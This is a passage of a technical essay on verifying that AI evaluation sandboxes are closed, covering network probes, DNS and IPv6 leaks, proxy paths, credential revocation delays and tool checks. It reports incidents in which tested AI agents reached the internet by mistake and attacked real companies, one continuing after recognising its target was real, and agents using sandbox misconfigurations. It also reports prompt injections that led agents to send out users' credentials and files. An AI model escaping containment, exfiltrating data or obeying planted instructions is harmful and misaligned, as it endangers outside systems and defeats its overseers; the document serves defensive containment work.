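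In their published accounts, Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Anthropic also calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration". The first term suggests that the two companies had different ideas of what the setup should be, and the second that someone failed to build what they had agreed. Irregular's plan to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers addresses a misunderstanding, but a well-documented setup can still be built wrongly.

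In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and the company had corrected this the same day. He also cited time pressure. Irregular says a developer typically wants results from at least thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The prompts described a barrier that, on Lahav's account, nobody had put in place.

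Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical in a test, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may misjudge what a model could help them do. This is a reasonable argument for opening some connections on purpose, with suitable precautions, but it does not justify an open connection in a test that the developer believes is offline, because nobody has chosen that risk or prepared for it. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular itself had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new containment process (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

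### Why a false statement can be worse than none

An electrician who doesn't know whether a circuit is live is fairly safe if they follow the rule "test before touch." A false "power off" sign can do more harm than no sign if it persuades them to take off their gloves before testing.

The false statements in the AI tests could mislead people as well as models. Anthropic had removed its usual filters because it believed the tests were contained. After the incidents, Anthropic said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had not told the models in any of the four prompts which systems were in scope. AISI, which had deliberately opened its tests to the internet, listed permitted and forbidden systems in its prompt. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that testers who know a connection is open are more likely to set limits on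 its use.

Boundaries were not enough to keep AISI's agents within the permitted scope. The false statement does not fully explain Anthropic's cases, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to what the models had been told, but later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about the evidence.

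Still, a clear and accurate statement can change what a model does. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model's actions barely changed. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never published its malicious package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

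On 31 August, Anthropic set out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and adopted them internally. Each prompt should state which targets and actions are in scope and what the network boundaries are. Testers should phrase those boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

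If the sandbox is closed, the claim and the instruction probably have much the same effect. If it is open by mistake, the claim is false and gives the agent a reason to treat any real website it finds as part of the simulation. The instruction still applies, because it doesn't depend on the state of the network. OSHA's "Do Not Operate" tags have the same advantage, because the order remains sensible even if someone has tagged the wrong switch.

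An instruction not to use the internet is worth giving even though an agent may infer from it that the internet is available. That inference can help the agent only if a connection is open, and in that case the instruction matters more to the testers than keeping the connection secret.

An instruction is not isolation, however well testers phrase it. Anthropic tested one such instruction by replaying the Mythos 5 run several times with an added reminder to leave alone any system the task did not name. The table shows how often the model stopped immediately.

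| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder helped, but most of its effect disappeared within a few model turns. The replays began close to harmful actions, when the model was already committed to its plan, so an instruction at the start of a task might hold better. However, Irregular says that its incidents usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run. Besides instructions, Anthropic's practices require by default a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation.

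### A network policy that nothing enforces

A prompt is easy to recognise as a label because it contains only words addressed to the model. Some labels look much more like barriers, such as a network policy in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across many computers. Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods, and operators write network policies to control the pods' connections. A policy can deny all outgoing traffic, and it is a formal object in the system, with a name and a precise syntax.

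Kubernetes relies on a network plugin, separate software that the operators choose, to enforce the policy. According to *Network Policies* in the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, a policy without a controller to implement it "will have no effect". Pods can make any outgoing connection by default, so a pod under an unenforced policy is as open as one with no policy. Datadog, a monitoring company, gives Flannel as an example of a plugin that cannot enforce these policies. Operators can add enforcement by combining Flannel with another plugin, Calico, according to SCS's *KaaS Networking Standard*.

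The same policy can therefore be a working barrier on one cluster and only a label on another. An unenforced policy is weaker than an OSHA tag, because the tag at least hangs on a disconnect that someone has opened, while the policy is like a logbook entry for a disconnect that nobody installed. It may also be more misleading than a prompt, because an engineer would probably not accept a sentence in a prompt as proof that a network was closed, but might well accept a policy called "default-deny-egress" that the system had stored without an error.

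A pod may still be exposed after the right plugin is installed. If it starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, it may run unprotected, and operators cannot tell from the Kubernetes interface when the processing has finished. Policies also add to one another, so if a second policy allows all egress from the same pods, the first no longer blocks any of it. Even a working policy that denies everything is only guaranteed to stop TCP, UDP and SCTP connections. Whether other traffic passes depends on the plugin. In the Kubernetes documentation, "isolation" is not absolute and means "some restrictions apply".

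Reading the policy back from the cluster would not reveal most of these problems, since it only confirms what someone wrote down. Kubernetes developers had a similar problem when checking whether different plugins supported the same policies. They built a tool that applies policies to a standard set of pods and shows the effect on traffic between them (Kubernetes, 2021). In one plugin, the tool helped them characterise a bug that kept blocking traffic after someone had deleted every policy. That error was on the safe side, but it shows that written policies and actual traffic can disagree in either direction.

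## Testing that a network is closed

A network may not enforce its written policy, so anyone checking whether a sandbox is closed has to send traffic from inside it and see whether any gets out.

Testing that a network is closed means verifying an absence, which is done by looking for something with a method that would find it if it were there, and not finding it. An electrician does this with a meter. A tester can do it with a probe, a small program that tries to send a message out of the sandbox. A failed attempt doesn't by itself show that the network is closed, because a broken probe would fail too.

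The simplest test is to try to fetch a public web page from inside the sandbox, but a failed fetch doesn't prove that the network is closed. The sandbox may lack the program or security certificates that the fetch needs, or the website may be down. The tester may have mistyped the site's name, or the sandbox may be unable to look up names but still able to connect to a numerical address. Even if a firewall did block the fetch, the agent may have another route that the fetch didn't use.

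Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from a company that sells AI agents access to outside services, warns against accepting a single failed request as proof of isolation. Its own script can make this mistake. The script prints "EXPECTED_PUBLIC_BLOCK" if curl, the program it uses to fetch pages, fails for any reason, including because it isn't installed. The script also runs curl with an option that treats an error page as a failure, so a website that answered "page not found" would count as blocked even though the connection was open.

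The guide's remedy is to send a second request, which should succeed, to an approved internal proxy. Success shows that the sandbox's network software works, but the first request might still have failed even if its route had been open, because the two requests go to different places by different paths. The control request has to resemble the request being tested, just as the known source used to check an electrician's meter has to resemble the circuit being tested.

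### Open, closed, open

A stricter design would follow the electrician's live-dead-live test. The tester would run the same probe where it should succeed, then in the sandbox, then again where it should succeed. Applying this method to networks is an inference, although published network tests already contain most of its parts.

Besides the probe, the tester needs a listener and an open copy of the sandbox. The listener is a server outside the sandbox, run by the tester, that records everything it receives. The open copy has the same software, tools and user account as the sandbox, but someone has deliberately left its internet connection on. It contains no agent and no real credentials. The test then has four steps:

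1. Run the probe in the open copy, with a random string in its message.
2. Run the same probe in the closed sandbox with a new string, starting it in the same way as the agent's commands.
3. Run it in the open copy again with a third string.
4. Look for the three strings in the listener's record.

The strings let the tester match each message to a reading. A server on the public internet constantly receives stray traffic, and without the strings the tester could mistake some of it for the probe.

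| Open copy, before | Closed sandbox | Open copy, after | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Nothing | Arrives | The route was closed to this probe |
| Nothing | Nothing | Either result | The probe or listener wasn't working at the start, so the sandbox reading is void |
| Arrives | Nothing | Nothing | Something failed after the first reading, so the sandbox reading is void |
| Either result | Arrives | Either result | The route is open |

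A message that arrives from the sandbox needs no support from the other two readings. Only silence needs them.

It may seem simpler to use one sandbox for all three readings, opening it for the first, closing it for the second and reopening it for the third. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy*, a demonstration from an open-source Kubernetes project, does something close to this. It starts two sandboxes, A and B, under a policy that lets only A reach the code-hosting site GitHub. The same download command succeeds in A and fails in B. The operator then adds a policy that allows B, and the command succeeds in B as well. Only the policy has changed for B, so this is very good evidence that the policy had stopped the download.

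The demonstration leaves B open, however, so it is a poor last step before an evaluation. Closing B again might not be enough. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the network plugin determines whether changing the policies on a running pod cuts connections that are already open. A connection made while B was open could therefore survive even though every new probe failed. Using an open copy avoids this problem, just as a proving unit saves an electrician from re-energising the conductor they have just isolated. The demonstration's method seems better suited to a spare sandbox, when a team first builds an environment.

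The tester should judge each reading by the listener's record, because the probe can report a connection that never happened or miss one that did. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, runs its tests on a system called Hawk, which it describes in *Sandbox Network Isolation*. In one of Hawk's settings, sandboxes reach the internet through a proxy that accepts each connection before the connection has reached its destination. To a program inside, every port on every server looks open. A name lookup also returns a stand-in address whether or not the named host exists. A probe that treated an accepted connection as a success could therefore report reaching a server that does not exist.

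Wrongly concluding that a network is closed is more dangerous than wrongly concluding that it is open. If a firewall lets messages out but blocks the replies, the probe times out and reports a failure even though its message arrived. An outgoing message can put other people's systems at risk even if no reply comes back.

Some networks also log refused connections. In Agent Sandbox's demonstration, monitoring software outside the sandbox records which sandbox tried to reach which domain. Unlike the listener, this log can show that the probe sent its message and that the message reached the barrier. But it doesn't prove that the message was blocked. CoreWeave, a cloud company, describes an audit mode in Cilium, the network plugin used in the demonstration, that logs policy violations without enforcing the policy. Kubernetes' standard policies can't log blocked or accepted connections, so on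 many clusters the listener may be the tester's only outside record.

### Finding every route

Three good readings cover only one route. The millwright killed by the debarker had locked out two of its six electrical supplies, and a tester who blocks ordinary web traffic may likewise leave other routes open. Before testing, the tester therefore needs a list of every route by which data might leave, just as an electrician begins by finding every possible source of supply.

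| Route | What it is | Sign that it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct IPv4 traffic | Connections to addresses in the internet's older numbering system | The message reaches the listener |
| Direct IPv6 traffic | Connections to addresses in the newer system | The message reaches the listener's IPv6 address |
| Name lookups | Requests to turn a name such as example.com into an address, which other servers may pass on | A request for a test name reaches the tester's own name server |
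| Package proxy | An internal server that fetches software from public libraries for the sandbox | The proxy delivers a package |
| Cloud service addresses | Special addresses that give a rented machine its settings, the time and sometimes credentials | The service answers, even with an error |
| The model's own API | The connection that carries requests to the model and its replies | The model replies |
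| Logging channels | Connections that carry records of the run to a monitoring service | A marked line appears in the service |
| Shared storage | A folder or online store that outside systems can also use | A marked file appears outside |

An environment called a "sandbox" needs the same checks, because default network access varies between products. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, gives each one outbound internet access unless the customer turns it off. Docker's default sandbox policy blocks private networks but allows internet access. In METR's Hawk, a sandbox with no network settings can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers in the same test.

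A firewall set to deny all traffic may still let some through. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, customers control traffic with rules called security groups, which do not filter traffic to Amazon's name servers, its time service or the instance metadata service, where a machine looks up its own settings. These rules also express "any address" differently for IPv4 and IPv6, so someone can restrict IPv4 and forget IPv6. Kubernetes network policies always allow traffic between a pod and the computer it runs on.

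Name lookups need particular care because the name being looked up can carry information out of the network. Docker's documentation used to state that a network marked "internal" would "completely isolate" its containers from outside communication, but until a fix in 2024, such networks could forward lookups to outside servers. The developers had published a repair openly because they did not at first think the problem affected security.

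AWS had a similar problem in 2026 with a tool for running agents' code, whose "Sandbox" mode it had advertised as "complete isolation". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that lookups still went out and could carry data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, AWS regarded this as intended behaviour and changed its documentation. BeyondTrust reports that AWS had also closed the route by late April. A tester who only tried to fetch a web page could have passed either product even though lookups were still getting out.

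A Kubernetes policy that denies all egress also blocks DNS lookups. Operators whose software needs those lookups have to add an exception, which deliberately reopens the DNS route.

The tester should also run the probe in each container, because a result from one is weak evidence about another with different settings. In Hawk, enabling internet access for one container enables it for all the others in the sandbox, except any that someone has explicitly cut off. Tools that run outside the sandbox, such as Inspect's web search, need a separate check, in which the tester calls the tool as the agent would.

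Some routes on the list should stay open. Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators permit one connection by default, to the model's API, with the keys kept outside the environment. In Hawk, the controlling program makes all calls to the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need that connection. A reply from the model is therefore expected under Anthropic's practices but would indicate a fault in Hawk. Writing down the expected result for each route before testing is safer, because nobody yet has a reason to explain away an unwelcome result.

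### Five routes in one sandbox

Suppose a team is preparing a hacking test on a rented cloud machine. The agent may install software through a package proxy but should have no other connection. The model runs outside the sandbox, and the team has already checked that the sandbox has no shared storage or logging channels. The team then tests the remaining five routes and gets the following results.

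| Route | Expected in sandbox | Open copy, before | Sandbox | Open copy, after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct IPv4 | Nothing | Arrives | Nothing | Arrives | Closed |
| Direct IPv6 | Nothing | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives | Open by mistake |
| Name lookup | Nothing | Arrives | Nothing | Nothing | Void |
| Cloud metadata address | No answer | Answers | No answer | Answers | Closed |
| Package proxy, approved package | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Open as intended |

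The listener can't record the last two routes because they end at someone else's service. The tester relies instead on the service's reply and, where possible, its log. An error counts as a reply. Some metadata services refuse any request that lacks a token, and Aident AI's script would report that refusal as a block even though the request had reached the service. The guide sensibly tells testers to try only the base address and never to request the credentials that may be stored behind it.

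The test can't begin yet because of the IPv6 result. The firewall rule may cover only IPv4. After fixing it, the team should repeat the checks in all five rows, since a firewall repair can change more than intended.

In the name-lookup row, the probe worked in the first control and got no reply in the sandbox a few minutes later, as hoped. But the second control failed, perhaps because the tester's name server had crashed, and nobody can tell whether that happened before or after the sandbox reading. The team can't use this row to judge whether the sandbox is closed until it has found the fault and taken all three readings again.

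If the open copy had no IPv6 connection, all three readings on that row might have shown nothing. The correct entry would then be "void" rather than "not applicable", because the network around the sandbox might carry IPv6 even though the network around the copy does not.

Fetching a web page over IPv4 tests only the first row, and this sandbox would have passed.

### Isolated except for one connection

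"Isolated except for the package proxy" combines two claims. One is that everything else is closed, which the first four rows of the table address. The other is that the proxy gives access only to packages, which one successful download doesn't test.

OpenAI described the environment in its July incident as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages through an internal proxy. Its agents got out through a flaw in that proxy. OpenAI's later technical report concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that offer "transitive paths" outside. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes the general point that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can reach. Testing that a network is closed therefore has to include testing any proxy it allows.

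The tester first checks whether the proxy blocks forbidden destinations. A request for an approved package should succeed, and a request for a page on the listener should fail. If the proxy will fetch any address, the sandbox has general internet access through it. The tester also checks whether permission for one name covers related names. Hawk's proxy matches each permitted name exactly, so permission for example.com does not cover api.example.com, but other proxies may match less strictly.

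The tester should also try sending data out. METR points out that an agent could upload data to an allowed host, although most people who allow a package library are thinking of downloads. On its more restricted connections, Hawk's proxy accepts only the types of request normally used for reading, with almost no content attached. It makes exceptions so that an agent can copy a project from GitHub but can't send changes back. An agent could still send data out under these limits because, as METR warns, they don't restrict the information that a request's address can contain.

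The proxy also needs a test, run from outside the sandbox. GitLab recommends limiting the proxy's outbound connections to the libraries it serves and blocking administrative functions that ordinary downloads never use. To check the connection limit, the tester runs the open-closed-open sequence from the proxy's machine, with the libraries as permitted destinations and the listener as a forbidden one. The tester needs the cooperation of whoever runs the proxy, who may be on a different team.

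A probe can also miss an open exception. Where Hawk permits only named hosts, programs have to follow the sandbox's proxy settings to reach them, and some programs ignore such settings. If the tester built the probe from one of these, it would fail to connect, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the route was closed when the agent could use it through another program. Running the probe in the open copy may not expose the mistake, since the probe could connect directly from there. The tester can catch this mistake by checking that the probe can reach an approved host from inside the sandbox.

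Another reason the approved connection must work is that a broken one could push an agent towards any route the tester has missed. Agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline, as they did in two of Anthropic's first three incidents, so Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge can be solved.

These tests check whether the service refuses ordinary requests. They do not reveal flaws that are still unknown, as the flaws in OpenAI's proxy were. A team that can't accept that risk has to remove the connection or put further barriers behind it, because passing the tests repeatedly does not make the proxy's software free of flaws.

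A pass also covers only the routes on the list at the time of the test. An operator can change a firewall rule an hour later, which is one reason OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly check whether its controls still work. Aident AI advises testers to save the command, time, policy version, expected result and actual result for every row. An entry might then read "IPv4, closed to this probe at 14:05 under policy version 12" instead of "offline", so that a colleague can see exactly what the result covers.

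### Probing the route or watching the agent

Many evaluation teams already review what their agents do, so they might hope to find an open network that way. They might infer that the connection is probably closed if no agent has touched a real system in a thousand runs.

The numbers don't support this. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, in environments where internet access was open by mistake. Take the rate as exactly 1 in 10,000 and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one incident in 1,000 runs is then

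1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases, a team could watch every run perfectly and see nothing wrong, with the connection open throughout.

| Runs watched | Chance of at least one incident at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Anthropic's first review gives a lower rate of six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 runs would have only a 4.2% chance of including at least one incident. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's total includes runs in environments that may have been properly closed.

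Both calculations probably make watching for incidents look more effective than it is. Irregular's figure is an upper limit. Incidents also cluster in particular scenarios (four of Anthropic's six harmful runs came from one), so a team whose scenarios gave agents little reason to look outside might wait much longer to see an incident. The team also has to notice it when it happens. Irregular explains that a hacking test fills the logs with attacks, most of them legitimate parts of the exercise, and that existing monitoring tools flag most of these too.

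Agents can also use a fault without causing harm. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations. None of these cases compromised outside systems, so a team that counted only harmful incidents would have missed them all.

A more basic objection to waiting is that the first incident to reveal the open connection may be a break-in at a stranger's company. Monitoring during a run is a poor substitute for testing beforehand, but it is still worthwhile because it may catch a route that the tester never listed or that opened after the test.

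A probe doesn't depend on the agent's choices. If the route is open and the probe works, the message should arrive on the first attempt, even if agents would have used the route in only one run out of a million. The whole sequence might take a few minutes per route, which is practical even on deadlines as short as Irregular's.

Not all testers have adopted the practice. According to METR's documentation, Hawk does not yet run a probe before an evaluation. METR tells users to generate the sandbox's final network settings and check that they permit only the intended destinations. This policy is more reasonable for Hawk than it would be for E2B because Hawk is closed by default. Checking the settings will catch mistakes in them, but not a network's failure to enforce them. METR tells people who run Hawk on other sandbox services to verify the isolation there before relying on it.

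A probe helps only if it tests the right route, since a thousand tests on IPv4 would never find an opening on IPv6. But in the incident involving the shared company name, Anthropic says the container had direct internet access, the most obvious route in the inventory. Sending one message to a listener before the first run would very probably have exposed it.

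## Testing that credentials and tools are withdrawn

A network test shows which destinations an agent can reach, but not what it can do there. Someone outside Anthropic reported an example in Claude Cowork, whose proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API because the product needs it. Instructions hidden in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to that API with an attacker's key, so the files ended up in the attacker's account. The proxy had checked only the destination, and a tester probing the routes would have recorded this one as "open as intended".

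A credential works wherever its holder can present it. Many are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as tokens that anyone who has them can use equally well. A tool can also act from outside the sandbox over its own connection, as Inspect's web search does. Testers therefore need to check credentials and tools separately from routes, though applying the electrician's sequence to these checks is an inference.

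### Credentials as stored energy

A credential, like the charge in a capacitor, outlasts the disconnection, and both can take time to become safe. Virginia Tech requires capacitors to fall to 50 volts or less within five minutes, and before anyone could reach the terminals. An OSHA rule for work on power lines, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2022), requires workers to wait at least five minutes after disconnecting a capacitor before they short-circuit it. Some capacitors recharge after being discharged, an effect that EFCOG, a group of US energy-facility contractors, calls dielectric absorption. OSHA tells workers who handle a capacitor while discharging it to treat it as energized.

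Unlike the charge in a capacitor, a credential such as a token can be copied and isn't depleted by use. Deleting a token from the sandbox therefore leaves any other copies valid, including one that an agent has already sent elsewhere. To disable them all, someone has to revoke the token at its issuer, the service that created it. In this respect credentials are easier to deal with than capacitors, because an electrician can't discharge every capacitor on a site from one place.

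Checking that a credential has been revoked is harder than checking that a capacitor has been discharged. An electrician can measure the voltage across the capacitor's terminals with a meter, but a token looks the same before and after revocation, so the tester has to present it to a service and see whether the service accepts it.

### Listing the credentials

The tester first lists every credential the agent could read. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which explains how the company secures agents in its automation service, describes where to look. By default, keys are stored in configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs receive when they start). An agent with a command line could also search login keys, the operating system's records of running processes, and logs from earlier work. On a rented machine, the tester also checks the cloud metadata service.

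The search should run under the agent's own user account so that it covers the files the agent can open. It also needs a positive control, so the tester can plant a dummy credential in each kind of place and confirm that the search finds it. A program that recognises one company's keys by their first few characters may miss another's. The list should give each real credential's issuer, account, permissions and expiry date.

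A search that finds no secrets doesn't prove that the agent has no authority. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs long tasks for customers. While the sandbox is starting, the service uses a token to set up the connection to the customer's code repository. The agent can then send changes to the repository without ever handling the token.

### Revoking a credential and trying it

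Once the tester has the list, someone revokes each credential that the agent shouldn't have. The tester then needs evidence that it no longer works. The electrician's proving unit has a close counterpart in a valid dummy credential, one of the same type and from the same issuer, but for an account with nothing of value in it. The test has five steps:

1. Present the real credential in a harmless request that it permits, and confirm that the request succeeds.
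2. Revoke the credential at the issuer.
3. Make the same request with the dummy credential, which should succeed.
4. Make it with the revoked credential, which should fail.
5. Make it with the dummy again, which should succeed.

The first step confirms that the tester has copied the credential correctly, because a service will refuse a mistyped token as well as a withdrawn one. The dummy readings show that the service is running and the request is correctly formed.

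The tester should try the withdrawn credential from a machine that can reach the service. Inside a closed sandbox, the request would fail whether or not the credential was still valid, so the tester would only be checking the network isolation again.

Services also differ in how they refuse. Jones and Hardt set out standard replies for bearer tokens, though not every service uses them.

| Reply | What the tester can conclude |
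|---|---|
| Request succeeds | The credential still works |
| 401, "invalid_token" | The token has expired, or is revoked, malformed or otherwise invalid |
| 403, "insufficient_scope" | The token lacks permission for this request, but may work for others |
| No reply | Nothing about the credential |

A 403 response does not prove that a credential has been withdrawn. A tester who tries to delete a file with a read-only token will be refused, even though the token could still download every file in the account.

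The issuer's confirmation isn't enough to show that a token has been revoked. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), a server returns the same success code whether it has revoked the token or received an invalid one. A tester who submitted the wrong string would therefore get a success code while the real token still worked.

One service may refuse a credential that another still accepts. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, a resource such as a storage folder can have its own access policy. Removing an account's permissions doesn't override that policy unless someone adds an explicit denial, so the tester should try the credential on each resource that matters.

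### The delay before revocation takes effect

Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long deleted keys kept working. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys lasted between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. Google had told users in the deletion dialog that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google at first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report as a top-priority bug in May 2026, so the delay may have shortened since.

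The keys didn't fade steadily, because some of Google's servers learned of the deletion sooner than others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In the second case, a tester who sent a single request would have had a 95% chance of seeing it refused. If each request had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 requests would be

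1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or 64%, and it would take about 60 requests to raise this to 95%. Requests from one machine may keep reaching the same servers, so the true figures could be worse.

Other credentials have different delays.

| Credential | How long it may work after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Google service-account key | About 5 seconds |
| Newer type of key for Google's Gemini models | About 1 minute |
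| Google API key of the type Leon tested | About 8 to 23 minutes |
| Microsoft access token, where the service receives revocation notices | Up to 15 minutes |
| Other Microsoft access tokens | Until they expire, after 1 hour by default |
| AWS temporary credentials | Until they expire, after 15 minutes to 36 hours, unless someone removes their permissions |

The longest delays come from the design of the token. Some tokens are self-contained, so the receiving server can check them without contacting the issuer, but it then won't detect that a token has been revoked. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) calls this a "revocation gap". Microsoft has added revocation notices for some of its services, but these can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an alternative in which the token is only a reference and the server must check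 it with the issuer each time. Revocation can then take effect quickly, but every request requires an extra exchange.

Waiting and then testing repeatedly is safer than doing either alone. Leon advises users to treat deleting a Google API key as a 30-minute operation, which is much like an electrician waiting for a capacitor to discharge. If nobody can revoke a self-contained token, the tester has to wait until it expires.

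Short-lived credentials limit this wait, but they work poorly for long runs. A 15-minute token would need renewing dozens of times in a run as long as those that went wrong at Anthropic. Whatever renews the token has lasting authority, so renewal should happen outside the sandbox.

### Credentials acquired during a run

A list of credentials made before the run can't include those the agent obtains later. One of Anthropic's models obtained credentials during a run in 2026, when it attacked a real company. A program can also renew credentials it already has. Microsoft issues a refresh token with each access token, and the program can use it to get a new access token without asking the user. If the tester revokes only the access token, the program can replace it, much as a discharged capacitor can recharge. If the tester revokes only the refresh token, the access token may still work, because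 some issuers can't revoke access tokens already in use. The tester should therefore try both tokens after revoking them.

On AWS, a team needs to remove an agent's access to a role before revoking the role's sessions. A role is a set of permissions, and a program that takes one on starts a session with temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button for revoking a role's sessions covers only those that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. An agent that can still take on the role after that will get new credentials that work.

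An agent can also create new credentials before a revocation takes effect. Leon cites earlier research in which a deleted AWS key worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. After the run, the tester should check the issuer's records for any credentials that the agent's accounts created during the run or while the revocation was taking effect.

OSHA requires continued verification when stored energy could build up again. A team could apply the same rule to credentials and keep verifying whenever an agent has a means of obtaining them. If an agent has taken a password from a stranger's system, only the owner of that system can revoke it, so the team has to tell them.

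### Calling each tool

Anthropic used to run Cowork's local tool servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software, inside Cowork's virtual machine. The servers were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed local databases they couldn't reach from inside it, so Anthropic moved them onto the user's computer. As a result, a probe inside the virtual machine no longer provides any information about those tools.

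The tester should call each tool through the interface that the agent will use and record three facts about it:

- **Where it runs.** The tester asks the tool to fetch a page from the listener. If the request arrives, its source address indicates which machine or proxy made the connection.
- **Whose identity it uses.** The tester has the tool perform a harmless action, then looks up the responsible account in the receiving service's log.
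- **What it can change.** The tester asks the tool to create, edit and delete a disposable record, and inspects the record from outside after each attempt.

A failed edit needs a positive control, such as repeating the call with an account that has permission to edit. If the second call succeeds, the first probably failed because its account lacked permission.

An agent's mistakes can do more harm if it can change data than if it can only read it. Anthropic says a team can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can write to a live one. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, so a tester who only tries to edit a file won't discover whether the agent can delete it.

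Read-only tools can still cause harm. An agent might read confidential data with one tool and send it out with another, such as one that can open any web address.

GitHub gives its agents read access, but they can only propose changes while they work. After an agent finishes, a separate program filters out forbidden types of change, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets. (A pull request is a request for the owners of a code repository to accept a change.) GitHub added this stage because an agent without any credentials could still flood a project with pointless requests. To test such a limit, the tester would propose four pull requests and check the repository after the filter has run. Checking earlier would not test the filter, because no changes appear during the run even if the filter is broken.

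### Three credentials and two tools

Suppose a team wants to test whether an agent can repair faults in a copy of a web application. The team has checked every route out of the sandbox and found them all closed. A search under the agent's account then finds three credentials that the test doesn't need: a cloud key in an environment variable, a repository token in a configuration file, and a token for the team's issue tracker in an old log.

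An engineer deletes the cloud key at the issuer, deletes the configuration file, and asks the tracker's administrator to withdraw the last token. Two minutes later, the tester tries all three credentials from a machine outside the sandbox, repeating the request that had worked for each one beforehand.

| Credential | Dummy, before | Credential | Dummy, after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Accepted | Accepted 3 times in 60 | Accepted | Still live on some servers |
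| Repository token | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Still live |
| Tracker token | Accepted | 403, "insufficient_scope" | Accepted | Can't post comments; may still read |

None of the credentials is fully withdrawn. The cloud key's withdrawal takes longer to take effect, and after half an hour all 60 requests fail while the dummy still works. The engineer had removed only one copy of the repository token, so the team now revokes the token at the issuer. The tracker's administrator had removed permission to post but left the token valid, so the tester can still read a ticket with it. After the administrator revokes the token, requests to read and to post both return "invalid_token".

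The agent will also have two tools, a file editor and a documentation search. The tester calls each one as the agent would.

| Check | File editor | Documentation search |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Inside the sandbox | On the computer that controls the test |
| Identity | The agent's local account | The team's documentation account |
| What it can read | Files in the sandbox | Internal documents and any web page |
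| What it can change | Files in the sandbox | Internal documents |
| Request to the listener | Nothing arrives | Arrives |

The documentation search tool passes the network test because it runs outside the sandbox, while every probe ran inside. Through it, the agent can still reach the whole web and use the team's permission to edit documents, which the tool's name doesn't indicate. The team replaces it with a tool that searches copied documents stored in the sandbox. The tester then confirms that the new tool finds a page known to be in the copy and that a request for the listener's page doesn't reach the listener.

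### Keeping the keys outside

The team could have avoided most of the work on credentials by keeping them out of the sandbox from the start. Relying on the model to protect them would be a mistake. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that included instructions to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt looked like a routine request from the user, so Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped this.

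GitHub keeps the key for the AI model in a separate proxy. The agent sends requests to the proxy without a key, and the proxy makes the authenticated call. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes how a firewall from Vercel, a cloud company, adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's own service keeps some credentials in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy identifies the session, fetches the right credential and contacts the outside service.

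These designs stop an agent from copying a key and using it elsewhere or after the run. But the agent can still use the key's authority by asking the proxy to act, so the tester still has to try the actions.

Narrow permissions reduce what the agent can do through the proxy. Anthropic warns against depending on them alone, because models keep improving and may be able to do more with a limited token than expected. It still uses them in Cowork, where each virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own login. This seems sensible, because a leaked session token does less damage than a leaked password.

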